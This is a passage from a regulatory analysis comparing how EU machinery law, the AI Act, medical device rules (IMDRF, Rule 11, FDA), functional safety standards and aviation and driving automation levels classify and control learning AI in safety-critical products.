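| Frozen neural network | Part A on the broad reading, Part B on the narrow | Part A on the broad reading, not listed on the narrow |
| Network that keeps learning | Part A | Part A, but only for the detector |

Point 15 of Part B covers "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", so it covers the first two detectors if a company sells them separately. It probably does not cover a built-in detector. Annex I applies to machinery and certain related products, and a safety component is a related product only if a company places it on the market independently. A built-in detector is part of the robot, and Annex I does not list industrial robots. Point 6 of Part A does cover built-in systems, but only self-evolving ones.

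If the company sells a frozen detector separately, it needs a notified body on either reading until harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, because only then could it certify a Part B product itself. After that, only the broad reading would still require a notified body. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 standards from the old Directive and plans to restrict their effect where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI.

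For a built-in frozen detector, the two readings give different results from the first day. A notified body must examine the network on the broad reading, while the narrow reading lets the robot's manufacturer check its own work. Yet the same network would be in Part B if another company sold it as a separate device, and the danger to the worker would be the same. The narrow reading therefore gives manufacturers a reason to build their own detectors instead of buying ones that someone outside the company may have examined.

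The answer also affects classification under the AI Act, because that classification depends on whether product law requires a third-party assessment. The built-in frozen detector is a safety component under the AI Act on either reading, but it would be high-risk only on the broad one.

The network that keeps learning falls under Part A on any reading, and Annex III limits what it may do. It must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The ban on hazardous changes would not allow the detector to learn to ignore shapes it had previously treated as people, but would probably allow it to learn to stop the arm earlier.

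A manufacturer can also avoid Part A by using the neural network for something other than a safety function. DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, states as a principle that AI assistance systems can support people but do not count as a safety function. For example, a camera could slow the arm when it recognises somebody at a distance, which avoids unnecessary full stops, while a conventional scanner performs the safety function by cutting the power if the person comes too close. But if the manufacturer reduced the scanner's stopping distance because it relied on the camera, the camera would perform part of that function.

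#### Learning that endangers people

Points 5 and 6 cover learning in the systems that protect people, but not learning that creates the danger. A robot arm could keep learning new movements without falling under Part A, as long as a conventional scanner stopped it when needed. This is reasonable if the scanner works regardless of what the arm has learned.

It is less reasonable when no independent protection exists. The crop sprayer in the Commission's draft AI Act guidelines uses AI to decide where to spray. If the AI only saves chemicals, it has no safety function under machinery law, even though a bad decision could expose someone nearby to them. Crop sprayers are not on either part of the list, so the manufacturer does not need a notified body. The AI is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, although it counts as a safety component under the Act.

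The result could change if the manufacturer added a camera that uses a learned model to detect people. The camera would have a safety function, so point 6 would apply on the broad reading. The manufacturer could then face a compulsory assessment for making its sprayer safer, while a competitor that left out the camera would not. The competitor would still have to meet the Regulation's essential requirements and assess the risk to bystanders, but nobody outside the company would check its work before sale.

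A rule based on the consequences of a system's failure, like the AI Act's definition of a safety component, would treat both sprayers as dangerous. Lawmakers could combine that test with condition (d) and require assessment by a notified body whenever a learned system could seriously injure someone and no independent device would prevent the injury. This would cover the sprayer without a camera but exclude the robot arm with a reliable scanner.

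### The move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I

Until July 2026, the manufacturer of a high-risk detector faced having to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements. The European Parliament and Council then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Article 6(1) still determines whether the detector is high-risk, but the detailed requirements must now come from machinery law.

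The Commission must therefore add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers given to it by the Parliament and Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period.

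The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports that VDMA, which represents German machinery manufacturers, warned of "burdensome double regulation" during the negotiations. The Parliament and Council accepted that the two laws might overlap. Record-keeping is an example, since the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year and the AI Act has its own rules on logs. A single set of requirements can also use concepts machinery engineers already know, such as danger zones and protective devices.

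Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues against the move. AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do, and workers can die if it fails. On this view, safety requirements for such AI are necessary rather than an administrative burden.

The move does not by itself lower the standard of protection, because the delegated acts must ensure a level consistent with the AI Act. But the Commission still has to turn the AI Act's requirements into machinery requirements. The AI Act's technology codes for notified bodies also do not carry over to machinery, so national authorities will need another way to make sure that a body examining a self-evolving detector knows how to test one. The critics' concern is therefore reasonable, though whether the move weakens protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

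Points 5 and 6 apply from 20 January 2027, while the delegated acts only have to apply by 2 August 2028. Notified bodies may therefore have to examine self-evolving systems against the current Annex III for up to 18 months. That annex already limits learned changes but lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as training data. Once the new requirements apply, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance until machinery has its own AI standards.

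Certificates from the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not show that a product meets the new requirements. The Commission told the expert group that a manufacturer with an old certificate can obtain a supplementary one for AI safety alone. A notified body must be involved for a Part A product, so a company with a frozen detector has to decide before January which reading to follow, probably without a final chapter on AI to guide it.

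## Classifying medical software by consequence and controlling its changes

Medical device law treats learning differently from EU machinery law. Regulators classify medical software mainly by how a wrong output could harm a patient, so a neural network and a hand-written formula fall in the same class if doctors use them for the same decision. Regulators control learning through separate rules on changing a product after approval.

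### The IMDRF matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) explains how to categorise software that has a medical purpose of its own, such as a program that reads scans on an ordinary hospital computer. It does not cover software that drives a physical device, such as an infusion pump.

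The manufacturer first decides how serious the patient's situation is:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health.
- **Serious:** the illness progresses moderately and is often curable, and treatment is not normally so urgent that a delay would kill or disable the patient.
- **Non-serious:** the illness progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment.

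The manufacturer then assesses how much the output matters to the decision. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency or supporting a diagnosis. Software that informs clinical management offers options or background without triggering immediate or near-term action. Together, the two answers give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

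| What the software does | In a critical situation | In a serious situation | In a non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

For example, software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth is in Category III if a doctor considers its output along with other information. If a manufacturer offers a product for several situations, the most serious one determines the category. A serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without professional support.

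Monitorability affects the category because the definitions include whether users have time to reflect on the output and notice an error. A doctor choosing a treatment for a slow illness can order another test, while a doctor treating a stroke may have to act at once. Transparency and the technology used do not affect the category, although IMDRF considers them important for safety.

A weakness of the matrix is that it grades the patient's illness rather than the harm a wrong output could do. IMDRF puts software that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes in Category II because their condition does not normally need urgent treatment. But a large overdose of insulin can kill within hours, and the matrix gives little weight to emergencies that the software itself could create.

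IMDRF also warned that the matrix was not a regulatory classification and that regulators would need to do more work to align their own rules with it. In a follow-up document, IMDRF (2025) links software features to particular risks.

### Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can generally assess class I software themselves, while the other three classes require a notified body. Rule 11 assigns software to these classes:

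- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
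- All other software is in class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of member state representatives, explains how to apply the rule in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019, revised June 2025). According to *Software under the medical devices regulations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, MDCG reserves the second part of the rule for software meant only for monitoring. Most monitoring software also informs decisions, so the first part covers it.

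The 2019 guidance maps the categories in the IMDRF matrix to the classes in Rule 11. Category IV corresponds to class III, Category III to class IIb, and Categories II and I to class IIa. Six of the matrix's nine cells lead to class IIa, and none leads to class I. Software that helps choose the next test for astigmatism is in IMDRF's lowest category, but in the EU it would still need assessment by a notified body.

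Cite Medical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* criticises the rule for considering how severe or lasting the harm could be but not how likely it is. The consultancy therefore expects software that calculates doses of cancer drugs, or even schedules medical procedures, to fall into class III. It adds that the guidance was partly meant to soften this effect but is not binding.

The criticism is stronger for scheduling than for dosing. A scheduling error usually causes a delay that staff can notice and correct, whereas a wrong dose of a cancer drug can kill a patient before anyone finds the mistake, so it is reasonable to put severity first for dosing. Rule 11 also classifies the insulin calculator better than the matrix does, because it is based on the harm the decision may cause. Under its wording, a calculator whose error could kill belongs in class III.

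### The US classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control it needs to be reasonably sure they are safe and effective. For class I, general controls such as registration and good manufacturing practice are enough. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as performance tests. Class III covers devices that support life, prevent serious impairment or pose an unreasonable risk, and for which these controls are not enough.

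*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) describes the three main routes to market. The most common is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device with no such predecessor is class III by default, but the FDA can move it to class I or II through the De Novo procedure. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Many class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale.

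Novelty therefore matters more in the US than under Rule 11. Once the FDA has accepted one device of a new type and set special controls for it, later devices of that type can use the easier 510(k) route. This saves work if the first device was well tested, but otherwise later devices can inherit the gap in the evidence, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

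### One stroke alert under three schemes

Suppose a hospital uses AI software that examines brain scans as they arrive and alerts a specialist when it detects signs of a possible stroke. The software does not make a diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The table compares this software with software whose diagnosis doctors would use to choose a treatment.

| Scheme | Alert for a suspected stroke | Diagnosis used to choose treatment |
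|---|---|---|
| IMDRF | Category III | Category IV |
| Rule 11, following the 2019 guidance | Class IIb | Class III |
| Rule 11, read literally | Probably class III | Class III |
| United States | Class II | Class III, unless the FDA has or creates a suitable class II type |

Stroke is a critical situation, and IMDRF treats sorting patients by urgency as driving clinical management, so the alert is in Category III. IMDRF lists diagnosing acute stroke as an example of Category IV. The MDCG guidance maps Category III to class IIb and Category IV to class III. But under the wording of Rule 11, the alert could also be in class III, because a missed stroke can delay treatment and leave the patient permanently disabled.

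In the US, the FDA created a class II device type for this kind of software in 2018, when it authorised a stroke alert from the company Viz.ai. The FDA chose the lower class because it judged that special controls are enough for a tool that works alongside the normal reading of scans, not because it considers strokes less dangerous.

That judgement depends on how doctors behave. If the software misses a stroke, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, and the radiologist should still find the stroke, though later. If staff start treating the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, the software is in effect helping to rule out strokes. The manufacturer would still describe it as an alert, and its IMDRF category would still be III. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of how long scans without an alert wait once a hospital starts using the software.

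The AI is high-risk under the AI Act whether the software belongs in class IIb or class III. The software is a medical device in its own right, so its provider does not have to ask whether it is a safety component, and both classes require a notified body, which meets the Act's condition of third-party assessment. The US class does not affect this result. The disagreement between IIb and III does matter under device law, because a notified body examines the technical documentation of every class III device but only a sample of a manufacturer's class IIb software.

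Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI sold as medical software is high-risk if the software is in class IIa or above, but not if it is in class I. The astigmatism software and the stroke diagnosis software are therefore both high-risk, even though they are at opposite ends of the IMDRF matrix. The MDCG guidance's example of class I software is an app that calculates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive, so any AI in that app would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

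### From locked and adaptive algorithms to planned changes

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to change little afterward. Significant changes generally need a new submission. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its model every few months would have to either file submissions constantly or let the product become outdated.

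In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input, from adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. The distinction describes the product in use, but not how often manufacturers replace a locked model or how well they test the replacement. A manufacturer that releases a carelessly retrained locked model every month may expose patients to more risk than one whose adaptive model can only adjust a display setting.

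The same paper proposed handling both kinds with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer states what it intends to change, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, covers both updates that people carry out and updates that software makes automatically ("continuous learning").

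A plan has three parts. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Part | What it contains | Example for the stroke alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should achieve | Retrain the model to read scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with limits each update must meet | Test on strokes from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release only if the model reliably finds more than 85 per cent |
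| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Fewer missed strokes on the new scanners, but possibly more false alarms |

The wording of the limit can determine whether an update passes. Suppose "reliably" means that the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be above 85 per cent. If an updated model finds 90 of 100 strokes in the test, its success rate is 90 per cent, but the lower end is about 84 per cent and the update fails. If it finds 360 of 400, the success rate is the same, but the lower end is about 87 per cent and the update passes. A plan that specified only a success rate would let the manufacturer release a model after testing it on a few patients.

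The plan must also specify what the new model is compared with. If each update may be two percentage points worse than the version before it, the fifth update could be ten points worse than the model the FDA reviewed without breaking the rule. US law prevents a similar decline between products. A manufacturer that claims its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

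*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes a real update of this kind to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease. The updated model had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against gradual decline in overall performance, but a subgroup compared only with the previous version is less protected against small declines that add up over many updates.

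This design answers the strongest objection to learning after sale, that nobody tests the changes before they take effect. It works best when the manufacturer retrains the model centrally, because if each hospital's copy learned separately, every test would need enough local patients with confirmed diagnoses. This problem is still uncommon because, according to *AEGIS* (2026), devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation.

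#### How many devices have a plan

Few AI-enabled devices have these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 such devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of these plans, 72 per cent reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

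*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, finding plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The two studies probably identified devices or plans differently, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for the other two years that Dabek and colleagues counted. On either figure, at least five devices in six have no plan. Dabek and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity and conclude that manufacturers face barriers nobody has identified. Another possibility is that many manufacturers do not intend to change their models enough to need a plan.

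#### Planned changes in EU law

The AI Act contains a similar idea. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented it in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. It also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the Medical Device Regulation, where notified bodies mainly control changes by supervising the manufacturer's quality management system.

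A planned update could therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under device law. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* (2026) notes that MDCG 2025-6, the EU guidance on how the two laws interact, discusses change control plans. Until the two procedures match, the safest course is to agree with the notified body on a single plan detailed enough for both laws.

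### Whether the classes track harm

If the classes work as intended, devices in higher classes could do more harm when they fail, but stricter checks should make those failures rarer. Researchers have not yet tested this properly for AI. Two recent studies examined US recalls, but neither compared devices by class.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), in 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 per cent of all the events took place within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through 510(k). Recalls this early suggest that testing before sale missed problems it could have found.

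In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8 per cent) had been recalled. Both studies draw on the FDA's list of AI devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

| Devices in Ren and colleagues' study | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
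| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Both studies link weak clinical evidence to recalls. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. The link is weaker in Ren and colleagues' adjusted model. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but plausible values ranged from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

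The link also may not be causal. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

The closest comparison by risk in either study is between devices that are eligible for review by FDA-accredited outside organisations and devices that are not. High-risk devices are ineligible. Manufacturers recalled 5.5 per cent of eligible devices and 4.1 per cent of ineligible ones. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the ineligible devices had the higher estimated rate, but the range again included no difference. The data therefore do not show whether riskier devices fail more often. Comparing the classes themselves would also be difficult, because nearly all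 AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which leaves few in class III.

Recalls are a poor measure of harm because gradual software failures are harder to notice than a broken cable. A model that misses slightly more tumours each year, for example, may never prompt a complaint. *AEGIS* notes that gradual decline does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's adverse event database. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that fixed a fault but were not labelled as recalls. The low recall rate for software-only devices may therefore mean that they are safer, or that their failures are harder to see.

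Direct evidence of benefit or harm to patients is even scarcer. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life, and most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

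The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some. Their figures are consistent with Ren and colleagues' count of 505 devices with clinical performance studies, because a study can measure accuracy on old scans without following any patients. But accuracy before sale can be a poor predictor of performance afterwards, as happened with the Epic sepsis model.

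This evidence supports better testing more clearly than it supports any particular set of classes. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies that follow new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances suit AI well because they let useful software reach patients while requiring the manufacturer to measure its performance in ordinary hospitals. For the stroke alert, the manufacturer could have to show, with data from several hospitals, that patients receive treatment sooner and that those whose strokes trigger no alert do not wait longer than before.

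### The proposed revision of EU device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the EU's rules on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The proposal would loosen Rule 11 so that more software could stay in the lower classes, and move both device laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The detailed requirements for high-risk AI would then come from the device laws, as with machinery.

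The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act made that move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. Unless lawmakers change this, the stroke alert will have to meet both laws from August 2028. The European Parliament and Council provided some relief by giving the Commission power to limit overlapping duties. They also let an organisation that wants to assess devices under both laws submit a single application where device law provides for one.

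The case for moving medical devices to Section B is much the same for manufacturers as it was with machinery, and perhaps stronger, because most medical software already needs a notified body, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The main danger for patients is a gap in protection, because device law has no detailed rules on training data or automation bias. The move would be safe only if lawmakers added equivalent requirements before the AI Act's own stopped applying, a deadline they set for machinery.

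Doctors are also concerned about who is liable when a learning system makes a mistake. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations in 37 countries, raised this five months before the proposal, in its response to the Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). It argued that a doctor who follows the training and instructions should not be liable for the system's errors, and asked for new rules on responsibility for self-learning algorithms. It also wanted medical regulators to have access to the algorithm when somebody complains. Neither a lower class nor a move to Section B would meet these requests.

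The change to Rule 11 could have a larger effect than the move between sections. Software that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, so its AI would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), and two layers of checking would be lost. That seems acceptable for the astigmatism software, where an error is unlikely to do lasting damage and an optician can easily correct it. It would be much harder to justify for software like the insulin calculator, where an error could cause an emergency in patients who were not already in one. A revised rule should therefore keep Rule 11's current test of how much harm a wrong decision could do, even if it takes the rest of its structure from the IMDRF matrix.

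## Grading safety functions, vehicles and aircraft

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sorts AI in products into two groups, high-risk and everything else. Engineers who design safety functions for factories, cars and aircraft use several grades instead, and each higher grade requires more work. Some schemes grade the harm a failure could cause and others grade how much control people have handed to the machine, so a system can score high on one scale and low on the other.

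### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one below. Engineers grade a device that has to act no more than once a year by the chance that it fails when needed, and one that acts more often or works continuously by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

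| Level | Fails when needed | Fails dangerously in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Once in 10 to 100 times | Once in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | Once in 100 to 1,000 times | Once in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 times | Once in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Once in 10,000 to 100,000 times | Once in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

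Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they will accept. Suppose a machine would crush somebody's hand once in 20 years without protection, and the acceptable rate is once in 10,000 years. The protection has to reduce the risk 500-fold, so it may fail at most once in each 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2.

These figures suit relays and sensors, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software faults come from design rather than wear, so IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods that become stricter with each level. Most of these methods require a full specification, which nobody can write for recognising a person. Testing alone is hardly a substitute, because a system would need the 30 million failure-free hours calculated earlier just to reach SIL 3.

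The 2010 edition lists AI among its software techniques, but only for predicting and correcting faults. It makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A developer may still use it if they can justify the choice to the assessor. But some international standards forbid AI outright, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

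### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades a fault by three ratings. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes the ratings in the 2011 edition.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | – |
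| Exposure (E) | Less than once a year | A few times a year | Once a month or more | Almost every drive |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm | At least 90% can | Fewer than 90% can | – |

Exposure measures how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, rather than how often the fault occurs. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM ("quality management") if ordinary quality control is enough. The standard sets out the grades in a table with 36 cells, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

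A lane-keeping system might suddenly steer a car towards oncoming traffic. The crash could kill (S3), and drivers meet oncoming traffic on almost every drive (E4). If fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could keep the car in its lane (C3), the three numbers add up to 10 and the fault gets a D. If the designers limit the steering force so that at least 90 per cent could do it (C2), the grade falls to C. If at least 99 per cent could (C1), it falls to B.

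Controllability therefore treats monitorability numerically. Drivers would fail to prevent harm in at most 10 of 1,000 such faults at C1, at most 100 at C2 and more than 100 at C3. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers failed to take over in 14.5 per cent of trials with silent failures. The thresholds are demanding enough that a fault with that result on the road would be rated C3.

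The grade determines how thoroughly engineers have to work. ISO 26262 highly recommends testing software against its requirements at every grade from A to D. It recommends injecting faults from A to C and highly recommends it only at D. Starting at C, it also highly recommends comparing the design model with the finished code, which adds considerable cost. The standard sets no requirements for a function graded QM.

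#### When nobody is driving

Khastgir and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle can no longer rely on its driver. The definition of controllability also covers other people at risk, such as a pedestrian who jumps aside, but engineers could hardly assume that 90 per cent of oncoming drivers would avoid a car that swerved into their lane. Without a driver, the steering fault is C3 again, and its grade rises from B to D even if the limit on the steering force remains.

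A manufacturer can add a second system to compensate for the absence of a driver, but this does not improve the controllability rating. ISO 26262 instead lets engineers divide a requirement between independent parts, so that two parts developed to grade B can together meet a grade D requirement. The engineers must show that the parts are independent, which is hard for two neural networks trained on the same images.

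### ISO/IEC TR 5469: how the AI works and what it does

A SIL or an ASIL expresses how reliable a function has to be, without showing whether anyone knows how to make a learned model that reliable. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this with three technology classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
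- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components in several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The report crosses these classes with six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | No |
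| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | No |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, but the resulting function cannot | No |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | No |
| D | Not part of a safety function and kept from affecting one | Possible |

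From A1 to C, developers can apply existing standards to Class I and need additional requirements for Class II, but the grid lists no acceptable method for Class III. At D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for every class, because the safety function works regardless of what the AI does.

#### Placing a frozen and a learning system

A frozen neural network that stops a robot arm when it detects a person belongs at A1. It is in Class II if the manufacturer can find additional methods, such as tests on independent data combined with a monitor, that reduce the risk enough. If not, it is in Class III and should not be used for this purpose. If the network kept learning from the factory's camera images, it could not remain at A1 in any class because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, continuous improvement undermines verification.

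The grid is clearer than the phrase "self-evolving" in EU machinery law because it separates learning during development from learning in use. It is also stricter about the latter. The Machinery Regulation lets a protective system keep learning if a notified body examines it and nothing it learns could be dangerous, while the grid allows this only for AI that cannot affect a safety function.

The software that plans the arm's movements could keep learning and still be graded level D, provided a conventional scanner stops the arm when somebody comes too close. However, the report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and learning could have this effect. Suppose the scanner fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If it has to stop the arm once a week, it will fail about once in 19 years. If the arm learns a shorter path that takes it too close to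 people ten times a week, the scanner will fail about once in two years. The manufacturer would have to set fixed limits on the arm's movements before it could credibly claim level D.

The grid is only an example classification from a non-binding report. The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on expert judgement and should move as researchers develop better methods.

#### The documents that follow

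The successor to the report is ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which has three parts. The first will contain requirements, which would give assessors firmer criteria to check. The second, which ISO/IEC proposed as guidance, also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The third gives examples. According to ISO/IEC's project record, the comment period on the third part's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

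In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on topics such as training data, and keeps that standard's grades from A to D.

### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI on four levels by how much authority it has. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The examples here are invented.

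| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts old maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Adjusts cruising speed while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies an inspection drone that nobody is watching |

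As the level rises, people have fewer chances to catch an error, but the level does not measure how bad the error could be. An assessor therefore needs to grade severity as well. A Level 1 system that suggests the wrong landing speed could contribute to a fatal crash, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field may endanger nobody. Aircraft certification already grades failures by their worst effect, and a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

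EASA wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system. A software tool used by an aviation company may need no qualification if someone independently checks all its output. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

EASA's rulemaking still lags behind its guidance. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, bases it on guidance for Levels 1 and 2. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper does not list a second proposal among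 its recent work.

EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the person in charge may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. People are least likely to catch an error at Level 3, so it most needs firm rules.

### Driving automation and the new UN rules

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation for cars. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. United Nations rules on driver assistance follow these levels and require the driver to supervise a Level 2 system. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its permitted conditions,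 and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

Levels of driving automation describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, so they are a poor measure of danger. Khastgir and colleagues studied a design for a Level 5 passenger pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. A Level 2 car on a motorway can do far more damage, but a rule that based duties on the level alone would regulate the pod more strictly.

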